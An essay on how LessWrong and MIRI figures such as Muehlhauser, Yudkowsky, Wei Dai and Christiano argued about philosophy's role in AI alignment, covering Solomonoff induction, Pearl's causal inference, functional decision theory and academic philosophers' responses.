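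One philosophical idea had already been mostly turned into mathematics. Douglas Hofstadter had suggested that if two people reason in the same way and each must choose whether to cooperate with or betray the other, both should cooperate, because they can expect to make the same choice. Patrick LaVictoire and other participants in MIRI's workshops replaced the people with programs that can read each other's code. A program can then cooperate if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. This replaces the vague idea of reasoning in the same way with a question about proofs.

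Muehlhauser thought people were good at turning mathematics into engineering but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics, where they tend to leave something out. His example was Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, and philosophers have argued since Hume about what justifies it.

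Solomonoff's method treats all observations so far as a string of 0s and 1s and considers every computer program that could have produced it. A program *n* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The prediction is a weighted vote among these programs.

Suppose the string so far is 010101. One program prints "01" forever, and another prints "01" three times and then only 1s. Both match so far. If the first is 20 bits long and the second is 30, the first gets 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight, so the method strongly favours 0 as the next digit. If a 1 appears instead, the first program is ruled out. Simpler explanations therefore get more weight, but only while they fit the evidence. If the string comes from any process that a computer could simulate, the predictions provably approach the right probabilities.

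Muehlhauser's *So You Want to Save the World* listed Solomonoff's work and Claude Shannon's theory of information among cases in which someone made a mysterious concept exact. Some sophisticated thinkers went further and called Solomonoff's work a perfect theory of induction. By November 2013, Muehlhauser was using it as a warning, saying that it did not fully solve the problem "for relatively subtle reasons", which he left Yudkowsky to explain later.

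One well-known reason is that no computer can carry out the whole calculation, because no program can work out in every case whether another program will ever produce an output. Another is that the weights depend on the programming language. A program that is short in one language may be long in another, and the theory provides no way to choose the right one. Enough data will outweigh the effect of this choice, but nobody can say in advance how much is enough.

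The method also considers only worlds that a program can simulate, but no program can fully carry out the method itself. A predictor that followed it exactly would therefore be absent from every world it considered, and could never represent the fact that it is a physical object that someone might damage or rewrite. Muehlhauser and Helm find a similar fault in the AI researcher Shane Legg's formal definition of intelligence, which leaves out the physical limits on an agent's computation and the resources it uses. This omission would matter a great deal to an AI that has to reason about changing its own code.

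Muehlhauser feared that a mistake of this kind could be fatal in the first self-improving AI. The example shows that a formal theory can look complete to clever people when it is not. It is weaker evidence that AI builders must repair such theories first, because engineers have since built excellent predictors of text without settling what ideal induction is.

### The 2013 debate

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime LessWrong contributor, accepted most of MIRI's assumptions but sharply criticized its plan. In *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013), he set out how much philosophy an AI would need to make the best possible use of the universe. It would need a full solution to moral philosophy, which depends on the philosophy of mind, metaphysics and aesthetics. It would also need answers about decision-making, knowledge and mathematics, or it might go on making poor decisions forever.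 For example, someone has to know whether simulated people can suffer before the AI runs millions of detailed simulations of them.

These requirements are heavy partly because the aim is so ambitious. Wei Dai distinguished Friendly AI from "AI safety", which means making sure that a particular AI does not cause a disaster. One commenter said he would be happy with an AI that made people on Earth better off and left them free to decide about the rest of the universe later. Wei Dai asked how such an AI would stop people from doing terrible things elsewhere. His question is fair, but an AI with this smaller task would need far fewer final answers.

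MIRI was considering having a small team build a Friendly AI. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought a key question was whether MIRI should do this or produce research for others to use. The researcher Carl Shulman expected a good team to demand very high standards of proof and to abandon any design it could not show to be safe.

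Wei Dai (2013), in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, asked how any team could meet that standard. He took the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar attempts have turned out rather than from the details of the present one. Yudkowsky himself had recommended this approach for problems where people tend to be too optimistic and unforeseen troubles are common. Wei Dai said that philosophers had fully solved almost none of their important problems, yet the design of a Friendly AI would involve many philosophical assumptions, some of which might stay fixed forever. He feared that "you'll solve them incorrectly while thinking that you've solved them correctly", not that the team would fail and waste its donors' money.

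A commenter made the familiar objection that solved problems stop counting as philosophy. Wei Dai answered that the problems that had left philosophy were mostly ones whose solutions people can check by proof or experiment, and that the problems of Friendly AI don't seem to be of that kind. This is a strong answer, and it means that the success of physics, which began as natural philosophy, gives little reason to expect similar success in ethics.

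Yudkowsky replied that hard philosophical problems are hard in a different way from predicting a protein's structure. He thought the answer should fit on a page or less once somebody had removed the confusion. Wei Dai pointed out that a short answer can still be very hard to find. For example, the answer to the P versus NP problem, a famous question about which problems computers can solve quickly, is just yes or no. He also thought that nobody knows how to justify a philosophical answer the way a mathematician justifies a theorem, so people can only look for faults and alternatives and slowly become more confident when they find none.

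Yudkowsky did not think academic philosophers' failures were much evidence about his own chances, because they thought so differently from him. But he said he would be nervous if Gary Drescher, an AI researcher who had explained free will the same way he had, had then spent decades failing to devise a test that could certify that a computation is not a person. Wei Dai asked about the people who came up with utilitarianism, Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction, all of whom had missed problems that others found later. Dai added that Yudkowsky used to say he had "solved metaethics", and that Dai had found the solution unsatisfactory and written several posts explaining why.

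Wei Dai made the stronger argument in this exchange. Yudkowsky may be right that the answers are short, and his account of free will takes only a paragraph. But he gave no way to tell a correct short answer from an attractive wrong one, which an AI project would need. The same objection applies to Muehlhauser's reading list. Philosophers who had studied Pearl and Kahneman might make fewer mistakes, but they would still have no way to check their conclusions before the deadline.

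Another participant, apparently Paul Christiano, doubted Wei Dai and Yudkowsky's shared assumption that these problems had to be solved before anyone built advanced AI. He asked for one example of such a problem and an argument that it could not wait. He thought people could build machines that pursue what their owners would have wanted after thinking longer, and that leave the owners in control. He argued that people can often do something without being able to define it formally, and that there are usually many ways to reach a goal, so it would be surprising if all of them required solving the same philosophical problem.

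Wei Dai said each AI design has its own problems, so he could not name one that applied to all of them. In Christiano's design, for example, someone must define "thought longer" and "in control" for cases where the AI itself influences people's choices. Dai also expected competition to ruin any cautious approach. People who cared only about the near future, or who thought their values were simple, would use each new AI system at once, while careful people were still working out how to control it. He believed only a single authority powerful enough to hold everyone back could prevent this. Christiano agreed that such an authority would help but saw no proof that it was necessary.

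Christiano and Wei Dai drew opposite practical conclusions. Christiano tentatively favoured anything that brought serious safety work forward by twice as much as it brought AI forward. Wei Dai wanted more time and preferred to make people more intelligent first, for example through embryo selection, because a failed attempt would not be a catastrophe. Christiano was right that nobody had shown the philosophical answers were necessary, but his own proposal was only a sketch.

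### How AI systems get their values now

Wei Dai had described three ways to deal with unsolved philosophical problems. The builders of an AI could solve them all in advance and program in the answers. They could have the AI consult human minds without understanding how those minds do philosophy. Or they could work out what philosophical reasoning is and program that. He thought the last was the most promising, though he saw little sign of progress. He distrusted the second because the AI might have to become extremely powerful before it could get any answers from human minds, so nobody could safely test whether the answers were sane.

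Current practice does not quite match any of these, but it relies heavily on human judgment that nobody has formalised. Developers train a language model on human writing, which is full of ordinary ideas about harm and fairness, and then train it further to behave as they want. Some of this training uses written explanations of values. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which it uses to train its Claude models, mainly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, and adds firm rules for some especially dangerous cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

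OpenAI has a similar public document, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and whose instructions come first when they conflict. Both documents are in ordinary English and depend on the model to interpret them sensibly, which Muehlhauser and Helm's genie could not have done.

A model that has learned the reasons for a rule may behave well in situations the rule does not cover. But it may behave well only in situations that resemble its training, and no set of tests can include everything it will meet later.

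These methods are much closer to Christiano's proposal than to the Golem Genie. Neither company has waited for a correct moral theory, and Anthropic tries to keep its mistakes correctable. If that works, the deadline for philosophy moves from the day somebody switches on the first very capable AI to the day people lose the ability or the will to correct their AI systems, and nobody knows when that will be. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Wei Dai still held that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. Human oversight doesn't remove this problem, because the people in charge may have the wrong answers too.

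Some writers hope that AI will supply the answers. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives three reasons for optimism: philosophy could progress quickly because it needs no laboratory, superintelligent AIs could devise ways to make other AIs good at it, and whatever enables people to know things about philosophy can probably be copied. But the lack of a laboratory also means that no experiment will expose a mistake, and a machine that copied human philosophers perfectly would presumably copy their disagreements. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* treats the subject as a separate part of making AI safe. It matters that the philosophy is human-like, because a machine could argue brilliantly from starting points that no human would accept.

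In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Ruthenis tries to describe philosophical reasoning exactly enough to program it, the approach Wei Dai thought most promising. He thinks the core of philosophy is discovering new concepts that divide a subject into parts people can study separately, whereas ordinary reasoning applies concepts people already have. In a spinning gear, for example, the motion of one fragment is a clue to the motion of the others. But someone who already knows the gear's speed and material can learn almost nothing more about one fragment from another. Ruthenis calls the fragments low-level variables *L* and the speed and material high-level variables *H*. Given a good choice of *H*, the members of *L* are approximately independent of one another.

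This fits the birth of chemistry well. It is much less clear that it fits ethics, because the formula favors concepts that describe and predict the world, and moral concepts may serve a different purpose. Ruthenis also does not say how to choose *L*, which philosophers often disagree about.

*Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes the more modest idea of using AI to find proofs in moral philosophy. A few philosophers have proved that a set of reasonable-looking moral axioms leads to a conclusion that many people reject. The mathematics is usually easier than what undergraduates do, but it is hard to find axioms with surprising consequences. AI systems can try far more combinations of axioms than a person can, and they already prove much harder theorems. People faced with such a proof must accept the conclusion or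 give up an axiom. The proof doesn't settle which, and most people will choose whichever seems less wrong.

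## How philosophers replied and what changed on LessWrong

In *Philosophy*, Muehlhauser advised anyone with a cutting-edge problem that academic philosophy is "one of the last places you should look". Causation and decision theory are good tests of this advice because people on LessWrong cared about both subjects, and philosophers and AI researchers had worked on them.

### Causation

Muehlhauser praised Pearl's work on causation as a triumph. In the March dispute, Yudkowsky had gone further and said that philosophers "just spun their wheels" on the problem because they didn't think in algorithms. A commenter who worked on causation replied that three philosophers whom Muehlhauser had not mentioned, Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines of Carnegie Mellon University, had done very similar work at the same time.

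Pearl and the Carnegie Mellon philosophers both use diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first directly influences the second. Pearl is best known for distinguishing what people observe from what they cause. A low barometer reading predicts a storm, but nobody can cause a storm by pushing the needle down. He writes *do(x)* for forcing a variable to take the value *x*, and his rules show when ordinary data and a diagram are enough to predict the result of doing so.

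Suppose doctors treat 200 patients and give a drug mostly to the severely ill:

| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 18 of 20 (90%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Severely ill | 40 of 80 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All | 58 of 100 (58%) | 62 of 100 (62%) |

The drug looks harmful overall, though it helps both groups. If severity influences both who gets the drug and who recovers, the right calculation weights each group by its share of all patients:

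P(recovery | *do*(drug)) = Σₛ P(recovery | drug, *s*) × P(*s*)

Here *s* is the severity of the illness, and half the patients are in each group. The drug therefore gives a recovery rate of 70%, compared with 50% without it. But if the rows stood for something the drug changes, such as blood pressure after treatment, the same calculation could give a wrong answer. The numbers would be the same in both cases, so the doctor also needs the diagram.

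Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines worked on how to find the diagram. Two correlated variables could be related in several ways, and the correlation alone does not show which is the cause. According to Carnegie Mellon University's account of the department's research, a third variable can sometimes make it possible to tell, given some plausible assumptions.

For example, a car needs both a charged battery and fuel to start. Across all cars, battery charge is unrelated to fuel level. But among cars that fail to start, an empty tank is more likely if the battery is good. This pattern fits a diagram with arrows from battery and fuel to starting, but not one in which starting the car influences the other two. The philosophers wrote algorithms that search for such patterns among many variables. The algorithms assume, among other things, that no two influences cancel exactly.

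Some of the strongest resistance to the group's early methods came from inside philosophy. Nancy Cartwright, a leading philosopher of science, had criticized them for a decade, offering philosophical reasons why they could not work, and Glymour (1999) replied to her. She doubted the methods' assumptions, and anyone who uses the methods still has to decide whether those assumptions hold for their data.

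Philosophers noticed how much the two projects had in common. The *Philosophical Review*'s notice of *Causality* (2001), Pearl's main book, called it mandatory reading for philosophers of science who work on causal models, and said one chapter dealt with many issues familiar from the Carnegie Mellon group's book. Statisticians, computer scientists, economists and methodologists contributed parts of the work too, according to Livengood's *On Causal Inferences in the Humanities and Social Sciences* (2011).

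Pearl has resisted the suggestion that philosophers could have saved him time. In a Boston Review article on *The Book of Why*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin describes how Pearl slowly came to see that causation cannot be reduced to correlation. Pearl (2019) replied that in the 1980s he already knew Glymour's project well, along with much of the philosophical literature on causation. He had challenged his 22,000 Twitter followers to name one idea from philosophy before 1990 that he had missed and that would have saved him "a day or two".

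If Pearl is right, the philosophers did not give him a shortcut. But his defence is that he had read them, which makes him an odd model for Muehlhauser's advice. Yudkowsky's explanation is weaker still, since the Carnegie Mellon philosophers did think in algorithms. Their success supports Muehlhauser's advice to think like an AI programmer but counts against his advice about where to look. A mathematics graduate student who read the comment said he had known of nobody in the field except Pearl, and added the philosophers' book to his reading list.

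### Timeless decision theory

The new idea in decision theory came from LessWrong, and it was difficult to get philosophers to understand it. A commenter called djc, who described himself as a professional philosopher, thought it was healthy for people on the forum to mostly ignore his profession, but he wanted the profession to benefit from their good ideas. The main ones he knew of concerned Friendly AI and timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky had set out in a paper of more than a hundred pages.

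Other users guessed that djc was David John Chalmers, based on the initials and djc's comments about Carnap and PhilPapers, though one of them called this evidence far from conclusive. Another later noted that Chalmers had made a similar point on Reddit about the value of small communities with their own assumptions.

Yudkowsky's theory is easiest to understand through Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. A very reliable predictor puts $1,000 in an open box, and puts $1 million in a closed box only if it predicts that the player will leave the open box behind. The player then takes either the closed box or both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can no longer change what the boxes contain. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that is the best evidence of a good outcome, which is taking only the closed box.

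But the action that would be the best news does not always have the best results. In an example from Yudkowsky's paper, a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them throat abscesses, while the gum slightly protects them. An evidential reasoner may refuse the gum because chewing it would suggest that he has the gene. This is a mistake, because refusing the gum does not remove the gene.

Yudkowsky's main idea is that people should choose as if they were determining the result of the computation that produces their choice, wherever that computation takes place. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already run the same computation, so its result determines both the prediction and the choice, and the player should take only the closed box. In the gum problem, the gene involves no such computation, so the theory recommends chewing.

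djc sent the paper to five of the world's leading decision theorists. Those who answered "clearly hadn't grasped the main idea", he reported. He blamed the paper, since readers of that quality should have been able to follow a clear statement. Another user said his eyes hurt after the first twenty pages, which happens to be the limit Muehlhauser recommended for an article. The episode is good evidence for Muehlhauser's rules about writing, which he was already urging on his own side.

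The idea reached a leading journal in 2020, when the *Journal of Philosophy* published "Cheating Death in Damascus" by the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as head of MIRI. The paper defends functional decision theory, a successor to Yudkowsky's theory that keeps its main idea. In the title example, Death has predicted where a man will be tomorrow and will meet him there. The man can stay in Damascus or pay to travel to Aleppo. If he follows causal decision theory, he can't settle on a choice, because as soon as he expects to go to one city, the other looks safer. Levinstein and Soares say that Death's prediction depends on how the man reasons, so he will die in either city and should save the fare by staying in Damascus.

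Yudkowsky and Soares had less success with a longer paper of their own. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who reviewed it for a journal, said in 2018 that the editors had rejected it. He published his criticisms to explain why the theory had trouble gaining support among academics and why he thought it was wrong.

One of his examples is a man deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. According to the theory, he should therefore have children, although he already exists and his choice can't change that. Someone in his position who ignored the theory would be happier.

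In 2019 William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, posted a similar objection on LessWrong. In his example, a person must take one of two boxes. The left box is free, and the right one costs $100. A predictor who is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times put a bomb in the left box if she expected the person to take the right one. She left a note telling the person that she expected this and that the bomb is there. Functional decision theory still recommends the left box, even though taking it kills the person.

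Defenders reply that an agent who always takes the left box saves $100 in nearly every case and almost never meets the bomb. This is true of the policy, but MacAskill is asking about someone who can already see the bomb. The two sides disagree about whether reason should guide each act separately or the general policy behind it. Philosophers such as David Gauthier had debated this decades earlier. Both sides also test their theories against reactions to imaginary cases, the practice Muehlhauser had criticised.

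MacAskill also asked when two physical processes count as the same computation. A predictor might use a simplified model of a person's reasoning, or just notice that people from the same town tend to take one box. The theory needs a definite answer because the right choice may depend on whether the prediction contains the person's computation or merely correlates with it. A related mathematical problem is that comparing two choices requires working out what would happen if a fixed computation gave a different result, which can be like asking what would follow if 2 + 2 were 5. There is no generally accepted method for doing this.

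djc had foreseen much of this history. He wrote that philosophy sometimes progresses when people work in relative isolation and explore the consequences of their assumptions instead of arguing about them. The isolation, he said, "usually leads to mistakes and reinventions, but it also leads to new ideas". Yudkowsky and his colleagues did produce a theory that professionals thought worth publishing and refuting. They also needed those professionals to find its hardest cases. Opinion remains divided even on the original puzzle. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 31% favoured taking one.

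### Linsenmayer and Livengood

Mark Linsenmayer, a host of the philosophy podcast *The Partially Examined Life*, doubted that "rationality" could justify throwing out more than 90% of philosophy, or that centuries of work were worthless because its authors had not known about cognitive biases. He thought Chalmers was a better model than Yudkowsky. Chalmers knows the science of his field very well, but he does not dismiss metaphysics, and he thinks consciousness is a problem for physicalism.

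Muehlhauser answered in January 2013 with *A reply to Mark Linsenmayer about philosophy*. He denied believing that philosophy is mostly useless unless it draws on brain science, and pointed to the progress that Hume and the logician Gottlob Frege had made without modern psychology. He claimed that science undermines many specific philosophical positions and methods, such as the search for exact definitions of concepts. This claim is much easier to defend than a diagnosis of the whole discipline, because a critic can examine each method separately.

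But Muehlhauser still called almost all philosophy useless for finding out what is true, and put the share of "crap" at perhaps 88% in physics and 99% in philosophy. This was harsher than his 2011 estimate that 95% of philosophy was of no use to him, even though his reasons had become more modest. He was right, though, that Linsenmayer had not argued for preferring Chalmers. Linsenmayer had meant only to give an overview.

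Muehlhauser had appealed to Sturgeon's Law, the saying that 90% of everything is crap. One commenter replied that if this is true of psychology, philosophers who rely on psychology may import a lot of fascinating nonsense. The danger was real, because later researchers failed to reproduce the cross-cultural evidence about knowledge that Muehlhauser himself had used. Another commenter listed the articles in the latest issue of a leading philosophy of science journal, mostly about physics and probability, and asked how his complaints applied to them. Muehlhauser agreed that this part of philosophy was often useful.

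He volunteered a second exception, the study of moral uncertainty, or how people should act when they don't know which moral theory is correct. His own institute had to answer this question too. Philosophers had mostly not developed their proposals with AI in mind, but he said the institute was "going to steal them anyway" to see whether they helped with Friendly AI.

Jonathan Livengood, who was by then teaching philosophy, had made a more damaging reply a month earlier in the comments on *Train Philosophers with Pearl and Kahneman, not Plato and Kant*. He agreed that philosophers should read Pearl and Kahneman, but said he had largely been trained that way at the University of Pittsburgh. His philosophy classes had assigned more Kahneman and Tversky than Plato or Kant, and his teachers had told him that conceptual analysis does not work. He also saw no reason to exclude work from before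 1980, since many of the best papers on cognitive biases date from the 1970s.

Muehlhauser answered that this training was unusual, because the head of Livengood's dissertation committee had worked with Glymour on research that Pearl built on. This answer conceded part of the point about causation. Livengood guessed that 20–25% of philosophical education at the 25 top-ranked departments resembled his, but admitted that neither he nor Muehlhauser had data. If the guess is roughly right, Muehlhauser described most of the profession fairly but overlooked a large minority that already did what he wanted. Glymour was one of that minority's leaders, and Muehlhauser had used his suggestion that universities short of money could stop funding philosophy departments as evidence against the field.

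### How much the post changed

Hostility to academic philosophy predated the post. In 2007 the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who had studied philosophy at university, argued in "How to Do Philosophy" that most philosophical debates come from confusion over words, and that philosophers should look for the most general truths that are also useful. In 2008 Yudkowsky's "Against Modal Logics" criticized the way philosophers often explain possibility in terms of possible worlds. He complained that this renames the mystery without explaining how a mind judges that something is possible.

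Muehlhauser first tried to measure LessWrong's opinion of philosophy by votes. Yudkowsky's essay had only 4 points at the time, while Muehlhauser's own defence of philosophy had many votes, so he concluded that readers valued the subject. Commenters objected that Yudkowsky's essay came from an older blog and that people who read the archives seldom vote. Other essays from the same period had similar scores. Muehlhauser accepted the correction and changed his wording.

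Links are a poor measure too. The page for *Philosophy* lists about fifty posts and comments that link to it, the latest from July 2026. Muehlhauser wrote five of the ten with the highest scores. Another is "Priors and Prejudice", a 2024 essay mainly about how people's starting assumptions determine which evidence persuades them. It appears twice because its author posted it on two forums. In 2025, users linked to Muehlhauser's post in discussions of decision theory and the moral status of AI. These links show that people remember the post, but not that it changed what anybody believed or read.

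A few entries come closer to showing influence. In 2012 somebody borrowed the phrase "diseased disciplines" for a post about a misleading chart in software engineering, so at least the label had caught on. The following year, a user considering a PhD in philosophy linked to Muehlhauser's post. It may have affected the decision, but the user could have found similar warnings in Yudkowsky's work.

Dissent also continued in Chris Hallquist's "Self-Congratulatory Rationalism" (2014), which criticised LessWrong's members for thinking themselves unusually rational without enough evidence, and for being more generous to one another than to outside experts. Members gave the post 75 points, so they were willing to reward criticism of themselves.

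*In defense of philosophy*, a December 2015 post that got only 5 points, argued that philosophy courses teach students to state arguments precisely and to answer absurd-sounding views with reasons. Its author thought the Gettier problems useful because they show that an obvious definition of knowledge fails. A commenter replied that people don't need to define knowledge if they ask separately whether a claim is true, whether someone believes it, and whether that person's method is reliable. The author admitted that he had gained very little from a third-year metaphysics course, because most of the answers seemed obvious after he had read LessWrong.

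Another commenter saw no conflict between the two posts, because a few hundred hours of philosophy may be very good for a student even if a career at the leading edge is a waste of time. This distinction is sensible, but it leaves Muehlhauser's claim about the leading edge untested. Somebody also asked whether Muehlhauser had ever retracted his "youthful indiscretions" and was told that he probably had not.

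By 2020 the tone was friendlier in places. LessWrong's editors promoted a long interview in which Livengood recalled the early forum as resembling high-level amateur or low-level professional philosophy, and not wildly different from what his colleagues were doing. But he was troubled that he could not explain well what might settle a philosophical disagreement, whereas scientists can at least agree on an experiment. On this point he was closer to Muehlhauser than most defenders of the profession were.

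The interviewer also tried to find out how original the forum's ideas were. Reason (2021) writes in *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language* that critics had accused the site of having "badly reinvented" much of analytic philosophy. Reason therefore offered bounties for clear precedents in academic philosophy of ideas that Yudkowsky and the blogger Scott Alexander had presented as their own. This was a better test than arguing about the site's general merits, because other people can check each precedent.

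The old confidence that LessWrong does better than academic philosophy also survived. *Deflationism isn’t the solution to philosophy’s woes* defends the suggestion that LessWrong outperforms analytic philosophy. The post compares about 6,700 philosophy teachers in the United States, who are paid for the work, with about 6,000 people who had ever commented on the site, nearly all in their spare time. It concedes that an internet community that ranks itself above an academic field is typically "crazy or stupid", but holds that such a claim can occasionally be true. The post is not among those listed as linking to Muehlhauser's, so the attitude does not depend on citing him.

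Muehlhauser probably had more effect through his job than through the post. He had wanted LessWrong's ideas written up in standard academic form, and one commenter offered to double his own monthly donation if the money would pay for this. Muehlhauser then ran the institute until 2015, and its researchers went on to write for philosophers.

Muehlhauser moved to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where he published a long report in 2017 on which beings are conscious and deserve moral concern. He drew on neuroscience and animal behaviour, in line with his 2011 advice, but also on a great deal of philosophy of mind. In an appendix he examined his own moral intuitions about particular cases, including simple computer programs, while warning that they might be unreliable. He could not determine by experiment whose suffering matters, so he consulted intuitions as philosophers do, but more cautiously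 than he thought they usually did.
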